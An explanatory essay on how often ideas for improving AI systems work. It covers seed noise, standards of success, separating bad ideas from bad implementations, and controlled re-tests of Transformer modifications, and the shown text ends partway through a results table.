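# What fraction of ideas for improving AI systems would work if well implemented

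## The question and what counts as an idea working

Companies and universities improve AI systems largely by trial and error. A researcher proposes a change to a system's architecture, training method, data or use of computation, builds it, and compares the result with the original system. A proposal meant to make the system perform better or cost less is called a capability idea. Researchers have far more of these ideas than they can test, and most of those they test fail. The fraction that succeeds depends on the ideas themselves, how competently researchers implement them, and, to a surprising degree, how they define success.

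In a February 2025 interview, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Jeff Dean & Noam Shazeer* (2025), Noam Shazeer said that if a researcher has a brilliant machine learning idea that is "just certain to work", then "it has a 2% chance of working if you're brilliant". Shazeer was a co-lead of Google's Gemini models at the time, and he co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer, the architecture used in nearly every large language model.

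The host, Dwarkesh Patel, had asked what a researcher's day would look like with hundreds of thousands of AI workers on call. Shazeer replied that it might resemble the present, since Google already has to coordinate many researchers working in parallel. He said parallel work suits exploration because most attempts fail, but someone who tries 100, 1,000 or a million things may hit on something amazing. He gave the 2% figure as part of this argument for trying many ideas. If the figure is taken at face value and attempts succeed or fail independently, 100 attempts would produce two successes on average and have about an 87% chance (1 − 0.98^100) of producing at least one.

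Shazeer's 2% figure is a practitioner's rule of thumb, not a measurement. He gave no list of ideas, count of successes or definition of "working", and he phrased it like a joke. Later in the conversation he said that improvements that seem good separately fail to combine "50% of the time". The two figures are compatible because the 2% applies to ideas when someone first thinks of them, while the 50% applies to ideas that have already passed several tests. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, explained in the same conversation that researchers never try to combine most ideas because the first experiment was disappointing.

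A team with a fixed amount of computation needs to know the fraction of ideas that would work to decide how many to test at small scale and how many to run at full scale. A forecaster needs it to estimate how much faster progress would be with more researchers, human or artificial. Patel attempted such an estimate on the spot. He supposed that today's research community has a 10% chance each year of a breakthrough on the scale of the Transformer, and asked what a community a thousand times larger would produce (by simple proportion, 100 a year). Someone outside the laboratories with a speculative idea needs the fraction to judge whether the idea is likely enough to matter that they should spend time on it or be cautious about publishing it.

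### Training, baselines and noise

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. During training, the model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every possible next token. The training program then adjusts each parameter slightly to make the actual next token more probable, and repeats the step with new text. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, trained models with 1.2 billion parameters for 44,000 steps of about a million tokens each. One run took roughly 16 hours on a machine with eight AI chips.

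Researchers keep some text out of training and use it to measure the model's prediction error, the validation loss. For N held-out tokens it is

validation loss = −(1/N) × Σ log p(tokenᵢ),

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually stood in that place. Lower is better. The exponential of the loss, called perplexity, is easier to picture. Fedus, Narang and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, reported a final loss of 1.838 for an ordinary Transformer of 223 million parameters, which they trained to fill in missing stretches of text. Since e^1.838 is about 6.3, that model was about as uncertain as someone guessing among six equally likely tokens.

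To test an idea, a researcher trains two models, one with an existing recipe (the baseline) and one with a single change to that recipe (the variant). Everything else should match, or the variant may win because it is larger or saw more text. Zhao and colleagues trained all their 1.2-billion-parameter models on the same text in the same order, kept the training settings fixed, and counted the arithmetic in each step to check that every variant stayed within 0.13% of the baseline. In a controlled re-test, researchers put many published methods through one such comparison in one codebase. Fedus and colleagues, a Google group that included Shazeer, ran the best-known one.

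People want a language model to answer questions, translate or write code, but validation loss doesn't directly measure how well it does these things. Researchers measure this with downstream evaluation, in which they give the trained model tasks and score its answers. Zhao and colleagues averaged accuracy over twelve benchmarks of science, common-sense and reading questions. Loss and task scores usually move together, though loosely. Fedus and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.87 between perplexity and results on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, but only 0.69 for WebQuestions, a set of factual questions.

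Two runs of the same recipe also give different results. A random seed, the number that starts a computer's random-number generator, determines the model's initial parameters and the order of its training data. *PolyPythias* (2025) studied the effects of both using models of five sizes, each trained with nine new seeds. This variation is called seed noise. Researchers can measure it by training several models that differ only in their seeds and taking the standard deviation of their scores, which is simple but takes a lot of compute. *Signal and Noise* (2025) first averages each run's score over the last few saved copies of the model to smooth out fluctuations within the run.

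The size of the noise depends on the setting. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) gives a standard deviation of about 0.008 in the loss of a 300-million-parameter model trained on a small amount of text. Zhao and colleagues trained their baseline with three seeds and got accuracies, averaged over twelve tasks, of 0.4820, 0.4815 and 0.4853, a standard deviation of 0.0021. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports much larger variation across seeds in the benchmark accuracies of 1.3-billion-parameter models, even when the order of the data stayed fixed and only the initial parameters changed. Zhao and colleagues probably saw less variation partly because they averaged over tasks.

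*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) compares repeating a run to measuring one object twice to learn a ruler's precision before claiming that two objects differ in length. The difference between two single runs carries the noise of both, so its standard deviation is √2 times that of one run. From Zhao and colleagues' figures, this is about 0.003, and they treat any claimed gain below roughly 0.005 as within seed noise. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports a gain that plainly exceeds the noise. The baseline's average score ranged from 54.0 to 54.5 over three seeds, while a preliminary round of training on artificial bracket sequences added 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points.

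A success rate is the share of a stated set of ideas that meets a stated standard. A base rate is a success rate from past cases, used as the starting estimate for a new one, and the reference class is the group of past cases it comes from. Suppose a researcher has designed a new activation function, the simple nonlinear step inside each layer of a network. If 6 of 30 earlier activation functions worked, her base rate is 20%. She could instead use all published changes to the Transformer as her reference class, or everything that students in her department tried last year, and each would give her a different base rate. Published changes have already passed an initial test that most of the students' ideas have not, and a base rate is hard to use without knowing how its cases were screened.

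### A ladder of standards

"It works" can mean anything from one favourable comparison to a change that every laboratory adopts. The table lists seven standards from weakest to strongest. Its last column shows how many of 100 hypothetical ideas would meet each standard. These counts are illustrative and don't come from a study.

| Standard | What the idea has to do | Ideas that meet it, out of 100 (invented) |
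|---|---|---|
| One win | Beat a baseline in a single comparison | 40 |
| Real gain | Beat a well-tuned baseline by more than seed noise | 20 |
| Useful gain | Also improve results on downstream tasks | 14 |
| Portable gain | Hold when other people build it in another codebase | 9 |
| Scalable gain | Survive scale-up to a larger model with more data and computation | 6 |
| Adoption | Repay its cost and complexity, and enter a production system | 3 |
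| Large gain | Improve the system by a big margin, fixed in advance | 1 |

The same 100 ideas have a success rate of 40% on the weakest standard and 1% on the strongest. One member of a laboratory could honestly say that 40% of its ideas work, while another, counting only adopted ideas, could honestly say 3%. At least half of the remaining ideas pass each step between a first win and adoption, but combining those steps with the first test gives 0.40 × 0.50 × 0.70 × 0.64 × 0.67 × 0.50, or about 0.03. The success rate depends just as much on which ideas are counted. An engineer who hears of ideas only once they have shown a real gain sees 3 out of 20 adopted, a rate of 15%, and will be more optimistic about research than the people who ran the first tests.

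Shazeer did not say which standard he meant. He probably did not mean beating the baseline once, because a change with no effect would do that in about half of single comparisons. He was talking about finding "the next breakthrough", which suggests one of the stricter standards. A 2% rate of large gains would be a far more optimistic claim than a 2% rate of real gains of any size.

Each standard exists because an idea can meet the lower ones and still disappoint. The baseline must be well tuned because almost any new idea can look good against a baseline with badly chosen settings, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step shifts the parameters.

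Downstream evaluation can reveal damage that barely shows in the loss. Attention, the part of a Transformer that lets each token draw on others, normally uses a function called softmax to turn scores into weights that add up to one. Sigmoid Attention drops that constraint and weights each position on its own. When Zhao and colleagues tried it, validation loss was only 2.4% higher than the baseline's, but average accuracy fell from 48.3% to 32.2%. The mismatch was concentrated in changes to attention. Another failed modification, to the connections between layers, raised the loss by 13% and lowered accuracy about as much as one would expect from that increase.

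The demand for a second codebase reflects the main conjecture of Fedus and colleagues, that gains may depend heavily on implementation details. A change can suit the codebase in which its inventors developed it and bring no improvement in others. Fedus and colleagues advise anyone who proposes a modification to try it in several unrelated codebases.

HybridNorm shows why success at larger scale should be recorded separately. It rearranges the normalization steps that keep the signals inside a network at a steady size. At 1.2 billion parameters, Zhao and colleagues measured a gain of 0.7 percentage points, which stayed statistically significant after they corrected for the number of methods tested. At 3 billion parameters, training collapsed. They repeated it with three seeds, and all three runs collapsed between steps 2,800 and 3,500. The pattern is consistent with a known instability of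 this arrangement in deeper networks. They used the same training settings at both sizes and acknowledge that other settings might have prevented the collapse.

Ideas don't always meet the ladder's standards in order, since some may fail on a small model and help a large one. Zhao and colleagues tested a simplified version of HyperConnections, a scheme with several channels running between layers. It lowered accuracy by 2 points at 1.2 billion parameters and collapsed at 3 billion. The scheme's inventors reported benefits in a far larger system, though the two results are not strictly for the same method. The sensible counting rule is to credit an idea with meeting a standard only if someone has shown that it meets that standard and those below it, and to mark the rest as unknown, so that untested ideas count as neither successes nor failures.

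An idea can improve a model and still be rejected because it takes too much compute or adds too much complexity. Fedus and colleagues tested a mixture of softmaxes, which replaces the model's single final probability calculation with a weighted blend of several. It raised the SuperGLUE score from 71.66 to 76.77 and lowered the final loss from 1.838 to 1.821, but it completed only 2.24 training steps per second, compared with 3.50 for the baseline. The baseline could therefore take 56% more steps in the same time. A fair comparison would allow it those extra steps, and the 0.017 improvement in loss may then disappear. The drawbacks of complexity are harder to measure. Shazeer told the Dwarkesh Podcast that complexity slows a system down and introduces risk, while every researcher wants his own inventions in the final model.

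The top standard needs a threshold stated before the experiment. One reasonable threshold would be reaching the baseline's loss with half the computation. Patel's "breakthrough on the scale of a Transformer" is a much higher one, and a forecaster who applies one threshold's success rate to the other will be far off.

### Three hard cases

Some results fit the ladder awkwardly, and the re-tests contain a good specimen of each kind.

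Transparent attention helps only with translation, if at all. It adds learned connections from every layer of the part of the network that reads the input, so that training signals reach the early layers more easily. In the experiments of Fedus and colleagues, a model with this change, trained only to translate English into German, scored 26.80 on the standard measure of translation quality, against the baseline's 26.62. The general-purpose version, which they first trained on a large body of text and then adapted to particular tasks, fell from 71.66 to 54.31 on SuperGLUE and from 17.78 to 10.40 on summarization. The idea therefore fails the test of usefulness for anyone building a general-purpose model. It remains a weak candidate for a company that sells only translation, because the gain is 0.18 points and Fedus and colleagues didn't publish how much translation scores vary between random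 seeds, so we can't tell whether the gain is more than noise. A researcher who claims that an idea works has to say on which tasks, and has to choose those tasks before seeing the scores, because nearly any change helps on something if there are enough tasks to pick from.

The Evolved Transformer, an architecture found by automated search, needed 11% fewer operations than the baseline in Fedus and colleagues' count (9.9 trillion against 11.1 trillion), but it ran 12% slower (3.09 training steps per second against 3.50). This is probably because, as Shazeer said in general terms in his interview, modern chips do arithmetic very quickly but are comparatively slow at moving data. A design that trims multiplications but breaks the work into many small pieces can lose more time on data movement than it saves. A variant with lightweight convolutions, which mix neighbouring tokens in place of attention,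 however, saved fewer operations than the Evolved Transformer and ran 16% faster than the baseline, although its predictions were worse.

An idea meant to improve efficiency should therefore count as working only if it saves running time or money on the hardware that people will use. The operation count is only a prediction of that saving. Unlike a verdict on accuracy, a verdict that the idea is no faster could be reversed by better-written code or a different chip, which could turn the same saving in arithmetic into a saving in time. The verdict therefore applies only to the implementation and chip tested.

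Whether GeGLU counts as working depends on the baseline. GeGLU replaces the older activation function ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. It computes two transformations of the input and uses one to control how much of the other passes through. Against a ReLU baseline, Fedus and colleagues found that GeGLU lowered the final loss from 1.838 to 1.792 and raised SuperGLUE from 71.66 to 75.96 with no loss of speed. Over five short runs of each model, the gap in loss was 0.052, about ten times the seed noise. Few ideas in their study had better results. Five years later, Zhao and colleagues tested GeGLU again and found almost no difference, with 0.4834 against 0.4829, a gap of a quarter of the noise of a single run. Their baseline already contained SwiGLU, a close relative that differs only in the shape of the controlling curve and that had performed almost identically to GeGLU in 2021.

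The two results are consistent. GeGLU improves on ReLU but adds nothing over SwiGLU, so whether it "works" depends on which of them the baseline contains. A historian asking whether its inventor had found something real should count it as a success, while a team deciding what to add to a current model should count it as a failure. The team's standard is more useful for estimating the fraction of ideas that work, because it indicates what another experiment is likely to yield. Under that standard, every success rate depends on its date, because good ideas become part of the baseline. A proposal that would have improved on the 2021 recipe may add nothing to a later one that already includes the same gain.

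## Telling a bad idea from a bad implementation

An experiment can fail because the idea was bad or because the experimenter implemented it badly, and the results usually look alike. The fraction of ideas that would work if well implemented is the success rate we would see if no experiment failed because of a bad implementation.

Let p be the probability that an idea works when someone builds it correctly and tunes it fairly, meaning that they search for good settings as thoroughly as they did for the baseline. Let q be the probability that a particular attempt meets that description. On the simplifying assumption that a bad implementation never succeeds, an attempt succeeds only when both the idea and the implementation are good, so

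observed success rate ≈ p × q.

If 10% of a laboratory's ideas would work (p) and it builds 60% of them properly (q), 6% will succeed. Dividing the observed success rate by q gives p, but the result is sensitive to q. With a 6% success rate, p is 10% if q is 60%, and 20% if q is 30%. The formula also assumes that whether an idea would work is unrelated to whether it gets built properly. If the best ideas tend to be the hardest to build, the observed rate understates p by more than the formula suggests.

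### What a failed attempt is worth

Take 1,000 ideas, of which 100 would work if properly built, and let q be 60%. Of the 100 good ideas, 60 succeed and 40 fail because of bad implementations. The 900 bad ideas all fail. That makes 940 failures, 40 of them good ideas, so an idea that has failed once still has a 4.3% chance of being good. In general,

probability that the idea works, after one failure = p(1 − q) / (1 − pq).

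If q is 90%, the estimate falls from 10% to about 1.1%, because a failure in careful hands is much stronger evidence. Each further independent failure multiplies the odds on the idea by 1 − q. Starting from 10%, the estimates are:

| Chance that an attempt is sound (q) | After one failure | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8.2% | 6.6% | 5.4% |
| 60% | 4.3% | 1.7% | 0.7% |
| 90% | 1.1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |

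The table holds only if the attempts fail for unrelated reasons. A team that reruns its own code will probably run the same bug again. Suppose q is 60%, but a team that built the idea badly once has a 90% chance of doing so again. A second failure by that team lowers the estimate only from 4.3% to 3.8%, whereas a failure by a separate team with its own code would lower it to 1.7%. Failures by two groups that download the same library, or copy settings from the same paper, are closer to repeated failures by one team than to independent failures.

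### How often the implementation decides the result

The closest thing to a measurement of q comes from Edward Raff, a machine learning researcher who tried to implement published methods from their papers without looking at the original code. In *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (2019), Raff reported that he succeeded with 162 of 255 papers, or 63.5%. To count a success, he generally required his own code to confirm at least three quarters of a paper's claims.

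The 63.5% figure could underestimate q, because a false claim would count as a failure however good the code was, though Raff rarely suspected false results. More of the biases seem to make the figure too high. Many of the methods were already well known, and he could consult lecture notes on them. Raff could also tell that his code was still wrong when its results fell short of the published scores, but someone testing a new idea has none to compare against. For a first attempt at a new idea, q is probably below 63.5%, but one implementer's record isn't enough to estimate how far below.

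Missing information seems to have caused many of the failures. Raff wrote to authors about 50 papers, and reproduced 22 of the 26 whose authors replied but only 1 of the 24 whose authors did not. Some of that gap may exist because people who answer questions also write clearer papers. He never reproduced a paper that needed a computing cluster, although he had access to one.

In a follow-up, *Research Reproducibility as a Survival Analysis*, Raff (2020) found start and end dates for 90 of his successful attempts to reproduce papers. They took a median of 53.5 calendar days and a mean of 218.8. Had he abandoned every attempt after 53.5 days, about half of those 90 successes would have counted as failures. Raff therefore proposes treating a failure as a paper that nobody has reproduced yet, much as a medical study treats patients who are still alive when it ends. Practitioners similarly warn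 that a good idea can take many tries.

Even without obvious bugs, an implementation can determine whether an idea appears to work. The standard example comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent acts in an environment, for instance by controlling a simulated walking robot, and training makes well-rewarded actions more likely. An algorithm called TRPO (2015) limits how far each training step can change the agent's behaviour. Its successor, PPO (2017), has the same aim but uses a method called clipping, which takes less computation. Researchers widely credited clipping for PPO's better scores.

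In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found nine other changes in the standard PPO code that the PPO paper barely described or left out, including rescaling the rewards, choosing the initial parameters differently and lowering the learning rate during training. They tested both algorithms with and without such details, searched for good settings for each version, and trained at least 80 agents for each average reward below.

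| Version | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the extra details | 3292 | 2513 | 806 |
| PPO without them | 2735 | 2142 | 674 |
| TRPO with the extra details | 3050 | 2466 | 1030 |
| TRPO without them | 2791 | 2043 | 586 |

A careful researcher who built PPO with only its central idea, clipping, would have scored 2735 on Walker2d, against 2791 for the older method, TRPO, and might well have dropped the idea. When PPO also has its other implementation details and TRPO doesn't, PPO wins by 501 points. When both methods have the details, PPO wins on Walker2d, roughly ties on Hopper and loses on Humanoid. This last comparison slightly favours TRPO, because Engstrom and colleagues searched for the best combination of details for TRPO but gave PPO the standard set. They also searched for the best combination for a version of PPO without clipping, and its average score was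 higher than the clipping-only version's on all three tasks.

The full PPO package works better than plain TRPO, but clipping, the idea people thought they were testing, adds little beyond the other implementation details. The experiment that showed this was itself easy to get wrong, and Engstrom et al. thank a colleague for finding a bug in their initial implementation of both algorithms.

Using an established library doesn't bring q to 100%. Hundal, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations*, ran five popular implementations of PPO on 56 Atari games, with settings matched to the original publication. Three of the five beat a professional human tester in half of their trials, and the other two in fewer than 15%. Even the three better implementations differed significantly from one another in nine games. In three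 of those games, this was because a default in a supporting library let one implementation play longer before the game reset.

Hundal and colleagues also repeated an earlier study that had recommended settings for another algorithm, DDPG. When they changed the implementation, two of the three recommendations they checked no longer held. For example, the earlier study had found that one network size beat the others, but with the new code a smaller network did just as well.

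In a recent case from language models, bugs weakened the baseline instead of the new idea. Models are usually trained for mathematical reasoning in two stages, first by supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions and then by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Several papers proposed blending the stages and reported better results than this two-stage baseline. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, 2026) traced much of the advantage to two bugs in shared software. The worse bug occurred in certain memory-saving configurations. When a training step processed its data in several portions, the software used only the adjustments from the first portion instead of adding up the adjustments from all of them.

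Fixing both bugs raised the average score after fine-tuning from 48.3 to 54.0, close to the 53.8 from an independent codebase. With reinforcement learning added, the ordinary two-stage recipe averaged 57.0 on six mathematics benchmarks, against 53.2 for the best published rival, which kept a small lead on tests outside mathematics. The baseline used in that rival's paper had a different problem. When Limozin and colleagues reran it with the published settings, including a learning rate ten times lower than other groups used, it scored 48.3 instead of 53.8.

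A bad implementation can also produce an apparent success, because a broken baseline makes its rivals look good. Suppose a fraction p of ideas would work if well implemented, a fraction q of comparisons are sound, and a faulty comparison reports a success with probability s, whatever the merit of the idea. The observed success rate is then pq + (1 − q)s. If p is 10%, q is 60% and s is 10%, the observed rate is 10%, which equals p. If s is 20%, the observed rate is 14%, which overstates p. Correcting for bad implementations can therefore raise or lower the estimate of p. Dividing a published success rate by q would usually be a mistake, because errors that make an idea look good are more likely to be published.

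The case also shows that failures can be less independent than they look. Several of the papers followed the same fine-tuning setup, and at least one took its baseline scores from another. Different groups published results in which the two-stage recipe lost, but those losses had largely the same cause.

Researchers may agree that something outside the central idea is spoiling the results but disagree about what it is. Reinforcement learning of language models often collapses partway through training. One suspected cause is that these systems use one program to generate answers and another to compute the updates, and the two round numbers differently. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, blame the usual 16-bit number format, BF16. They switched to FP16, which distinguishes values eight times more finely over a narrower range, and report more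 stable training across several algorithms, several model families and two codebases. If they are right, some algorithmic fixes addressed a problem that a few lines of configuration could remove.

*Beyond Precision* (2026), however, reports an FP16 run that collapsed much as the BF16 run had. Lowering the learning rate on a schedule then stabilized it. The two results come from different set-ups, and each could be right for its own. A newcomer also can't simply look up the correct recipe. *Part I* (2025), which examines common techniques in this area, notes that papers recommend conflicting solutions to the same problem. For example, the popular method GRPO divides rewards by a measure of their spread, but a later variant removes that step to avoid bias.

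### Ideas that waited for their hardware

In some periods nobody can implement an idea well. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) presents deep neural networks as an example. It dates the invention of backpropagation, the procedure that works out how each parameter should change during training, to 1963. Deep convolutional networks, which look for local patterns across an image, followed in 1982, and researchers trained them with backpropagation in 1989. Most of the algorithmic parts were in place by then, but researchers did not widely accept deep networks as promising until the 2010s.

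The main change was in computation. The general-purpose processors of the 1980s and 1990s handled instructions largely one after another and spent much of their time moving data to and from memory, so they were poorly suited to the large matrix multiplications in a neural network. Specialized machines existed, but they cost too much and had no shared software. In the 2000s, researchers began to train networks on graphics processors, chips designed for video games that do many simple calculations at once. Deeper networks became practical, and scores on ImageNet, a large image-recognition benchmark, jumped in 2011, 2012 and 2015. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to recognize cats. A year later, another team did the same with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

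Software also held the idea back. Until the mid-1990s, AI students mostly learned LISP and Prolog, which were made for manipulating logical statements and were cumbersome for writing neural networks. Better-suited tools such as Torch arrived only in the early 2000s.

Hooker uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases in which an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than its rivals. Poor hardware had pushed q close to zero for deep networks. When q is zero, even fifty failed attempts leave p unchanged. In 1995, decades of disappointing results were therefore very little evidence against deep networks.

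Stories like this one can make failed ideas look more promising than they are, because historians write about the neglected ideas that later succeeded and nobody keeps a list of those that were rightly neglected. Hooker acknowledges that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware. She suggests that current hardware may be holding back the capsule network (2017), an image-recognition design meant to handle rotation and the arrangement of parts better than convolutional networks do. It runs reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on AI chips, which explains why few people could test it at scale but isn't evidence that it would beat convolutional networks in a fair test. Similarly, *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) suggests that hardware built for Transformers may be leading researchers to neglect text diffusion, which generates text by refining a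 noisy draft, but such neglect wouldn't be evidence that text diffusion works better.

A definition of "well implemented" should therefore specify a date and a list of tools. For a team deciding what to test this year, it should mean well implemented on hardware and software the team can get, so an idea that needs a chip nobody makes counts as not working yet. A long-range forecaster can reasonably use a looser definition, and will get a higher p.

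### When to stop blaming the code

All this lets the defender of a failed idea blame the settings, a bug in the library, or the lack of a suitable chip. If any failure can be blamed on the implementation, then claims about p are unfalsifiable, and distinguishing bad ideas from bad implementations has made matters worse.

A researcher can cheat by waiting until an experiment fails to decide that her implementation was probably bad. Suppose she gives her idea a 10% chance and says before the experiment that her implementation is 90% likely to be sound. If the experiment fails, her estimate for the idea should drop to 1.1%. But if she then decides the implementation was only 20% likely to be sound, the estimate is still 8.2%, and she can do the same after every failure.

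When a speculative idea fails, a researcher has reason to be only slightly more suspicious of her code. If p is the probability that the idea is good and q is the probability that the implementation is good, the probability that the implementation was bad, given a failure, is (1 − q)/(1 − pq). With p at 10% and q at 60%, a failure raises that probability from 40% to only 43%, because the idea would probably have failed anyway. With p at 90%, as it might be for a well-proven method, a failure raises it to 87%, which makes bad code a good explanation.

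The remedy is to settle what will count as a fair attempt before seeing any results. Three commitments do most of the work.

In a fair comparison, the new idea gets the same tuning budget as the baseline, for instance twenty training runs each over the same range of learning rates. Unequal tuning can create an apparent gain or hide a real one. Raff cites a study of neural recommendation systems in which only 7 of 18 papers could be reproduced with reasonable effort, and better-tuned older methods could beat 6 of the 7. Controlled re-tests that don't tune each published method individually may instead underestimate the new ideas.

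The code has to reproduce a known result before anyone uses it to judge an untested idea. As the calculation above shows, when a method that certainly works fails, the implementation must be at fault. The check should also cover the baseline, ideally against a second codebase, which is how Limozin and colleagues confirmed their repairs. The essay *Touch reality as soon as possible (when doing machine learning research)* gives an example of skipping this step. Its author spent several unsuccessful months on a project that relied on Bayesian neural networks, which are meant to represent how uncertain their predictions are. A few months later, an engineer at the same research centre found that many such algorithms, including the one in the project, often failed on four-dimensional toy problems.

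Finally, the researcher writes down the result that will make her drop the idea. She might decide to stop if, after the twenty runs, the best version fails to lower the validation loss by 0.01 when run with three seeds. Setting this threshold in advance matters more than its exact value. The same essay describes a month spent on networks that process sentences as trees, most of it on fixing software problems. The author blames this on a false feeling that ideas are scarce, and thinks that having other ideas would have made it easier to treat the implementation trouble as evidence against this one.

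An equal tuning budget is not perfectly fair. The baseline's starting settings may reflect years of tuning by other people, while the new idea has had none and may need settings that nobody has thought to try. A researcher can allow for this by adding runs to tune the settings that only the new idea has, as long as she fixes the number of extra runs in advance.

The rule will also discard some good ideas. If it raises q from 60% to 90%, one working idea in ten still fails its test, down from four in ten. That loss is usually acceptable for a team with more ideas than it can test, because the next untried idea has a 10% chance of working and the one that just failed has a 1.1% chance. The team can note what would justify another attempt, such as a new chip, a bug found in a library it used, or a success by an independent group.

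## How often published methods survive a controlled re-test

A controlled re-test is the closest thing to a fair trial of many ideas at once, and it can reveal failures that the inventors missed or had no reason to report. Researchers have run two large re-tests of changes to the Transformer, five years apart. In both, most of the changes didn't help, but the success rate depends heavily on what counts as success.

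### Fifty-one variants in one codebase

By 2021, researchers had proposed dozens of changes to the Transformer, but the most widely used models had adopted few of them. To find out why, Narang, Fedus and colleagues at Google re-tested 51 variants that year. Some replaced a small part, such as the activation function or a normalization step. Others changed the number of layers, made several layers share the same parameters, or replaced attention altogether.

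The re-test used the same tasks, optimizer (the rule that turns prediction errors into parameter changes) and hyperparameters (settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate) for every model. With a few exceptions, each model also had either a parameter count or a number of operations close to the baseline's. Every model was trained on about 34 billion tokens, then trained further on the SuperGLUE, summarization and WebQuestions tasks. A separate copy of each model was trained from scratch to translate English into German.

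Narang and colleagues concluded that most of the changes did not meaningfully improve performance. They didn't say how many did, but the number can be counted in several ways from their results.

| Standard | Variants that meet it, out of 51 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Higher SuperGLUE score than the baseline | 28 | 55% |
| Lower final loss than the baseline | 15 | 29% |
| Final loss lower by more than 0.014 | 10 | 20% |
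| The same, with no extra parameters or operations | 6 | 12% |
| The same, with better scores on all four tasks | 4 | 8% |

The 0.014 threshold allows for seed noise. The loss had a standard deviation of 0.005 across five short baseline runs, so the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about 0.007, and the threshold is twice that. This assumes that full-length runs vary about as much as short ones. Looking back at the study, Zhao and colleagues put the number of meaningful improvements at about five out of more than 40, which agrees with the stricter rows.

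More than half of the variants beat the baseline on SuperGLUE, including 13 whose loss was no better than the baseline's. The baseline may have scored low by chance. Narang and colleagues compared all 51 variants with the same baseline score, so a low score would have made every variant look better. They give two figures for that score, 71.66 in their results and 70.97 in the accompanying discussion.

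The loss counts are more reliable. Narang and colleagues repeated most of the comparison with a different baseline, which represented each token's position in the text differently. Of the 15 variants that had a lower loss than the original baseline in the main experiment, 12 also beat the new one. The other three were an 18-layer model and two changes to the tables that convert tokens into vectors, and each had lowered the loss by at most 0.011 in the main experiment.

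Most of the helpful changes were minor, made the model bigger or slower, or came from the codebase in which Narang and colleagues ran the tests. The four variants in the last row of the table are all minor changes and represent only two separate ideas. Three are closely related gated activation functions, and the fourth is RMS normalization, a simpler version of the usual normalization step that also ran 5% faster.

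A strict rule about size would also have excluded one of the most valuable ideas in the set. A mixture of experts contains many sub-networks and uses only a few for each token. The two versions that Narang and colleagues tested improved the loss and all four task scores with only 5% more operations, but they had about three and five times as many parameters as the baseline. DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, uses this design. The design should count as a success for a company with enough memory, but probably not for one that wants to run a model on a phone.

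Mixture of experts and the Synthesizer both came from the codebase used for the re-test. The Synthesizer lets a model calculate attention weights without comparing pairs of tokens. The three variants that replaced ordinary attention entirely did badly, but two that added the new kind to ordinary attention lowered the loss by 0.010.

Several inventors of the winning methods were also on the team that ran the re-test. Noam Shazeer and William Fedus helped invent the Switch Transformer, a mixture of experts, and Yi Tay helped invent the Synthesizer. Their methods may have done well without any favouritism, because the inventors had already learned which version of their idea suited that code, while outsiders' methods arrived without that preparation. So q, as defined earlier, was probably higher for the team's own methods than for the rest.

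Narang and colleagues tried to rule out bad implementations by asking the inventors of 12 techniques to review the code. All six who replied confirmed that it was correct. Gross errors are therefore unlikely in those six implementations, but correct code can still run with unsuitable settings.

To see how much the settings mattered, they tuned one method, the Universal Transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly instead of stacking different layers. With the shared settings, its loss after a short run was 2.40, against 2.182 for the baseline. Of the 25 configurations they tried, only two improved on the first result, and the best reached 2.265. Tuning closed about 60% of the gap, but the method still did worse than the baseline. Tuning also changed the idea being tested, because both configurations that improved the loss reduced the number of repetitions from 16 to 2.

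### Nineteen changes at a larger scale

Zhao and colleagues at Tencent repeated the exercise in 2026 with larger models. GeGLU was the only change they tested that the earlier study had also covered. They trained each of their 1.2-billion-parameter models on 23 billion tokens, and their main measure was average accuracy on twelve tasks. Their count of 20 modifications includes the unmodified baseline. The other 19 are ten changes to attention, three to the feed-forward layers (where the activation function sits), two to normalization and four to the connections between layers. Three of the 19 are combinations of other changes.

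Six of the 19 changes (32%) scored more than two standard deviations above the baseline's average, six scored more than two below it, and seven fell in between. Some of the apparent improvements could be luck. If 19 useless changes each had a 5% chance of looking significant, the chance that at least one would is 1 − 0.95^19, or 62%. Zhao and colleagues therefore applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.26%. Two of the 19 changes (11%), Softpick and HybridNorm, met that threshold. Both results are less certain than they look, because the calculation treats a noise estimate from three baseline runs as exact.

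The study also tested Softmax-Cap, which was in effect an accidental placebo. It limits attention scores to between −50 and 50, but scores almost never reach those limits in texts as short as the ones in this experiment. The model was therefore nearly a rerun of the baseline, yet it scored 0.25 percentage points higher. Four of the six apparent improvements were only about half a point. The best supported of those four is QK-Norm, which rescales the two sets of vectors that attention compares so that a vector's length alone can't make an attention score very large. Zhao and colleagues trained it with three seeds and found a clear advantage over the three baseline runs.

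They then trained 12 of the changes at 3 billion parameters. Seven had scored above the baseline at the smaller size, and all seven did so again. Two that had failed badly at the smaller size, Sigmoid Attention and AttnRes, failed badly again. The other three, including HybridNorm, collapsed during training. The table shows the gains in average accuracy for the six apparent improvements and for two combinations that had looked less impressive.

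| Change | Gain at 1.2 billion (points) | Passed the correction | Gain at 3 billion (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softpick | 0.93 | yes | 0.95 |
| HybridNorm | 0.67 | yes | training collapsed |
| QK-Norm | 0.53 | no | 1.39 |
| Sandwich Norm | 0.51 | no | 0.99 |
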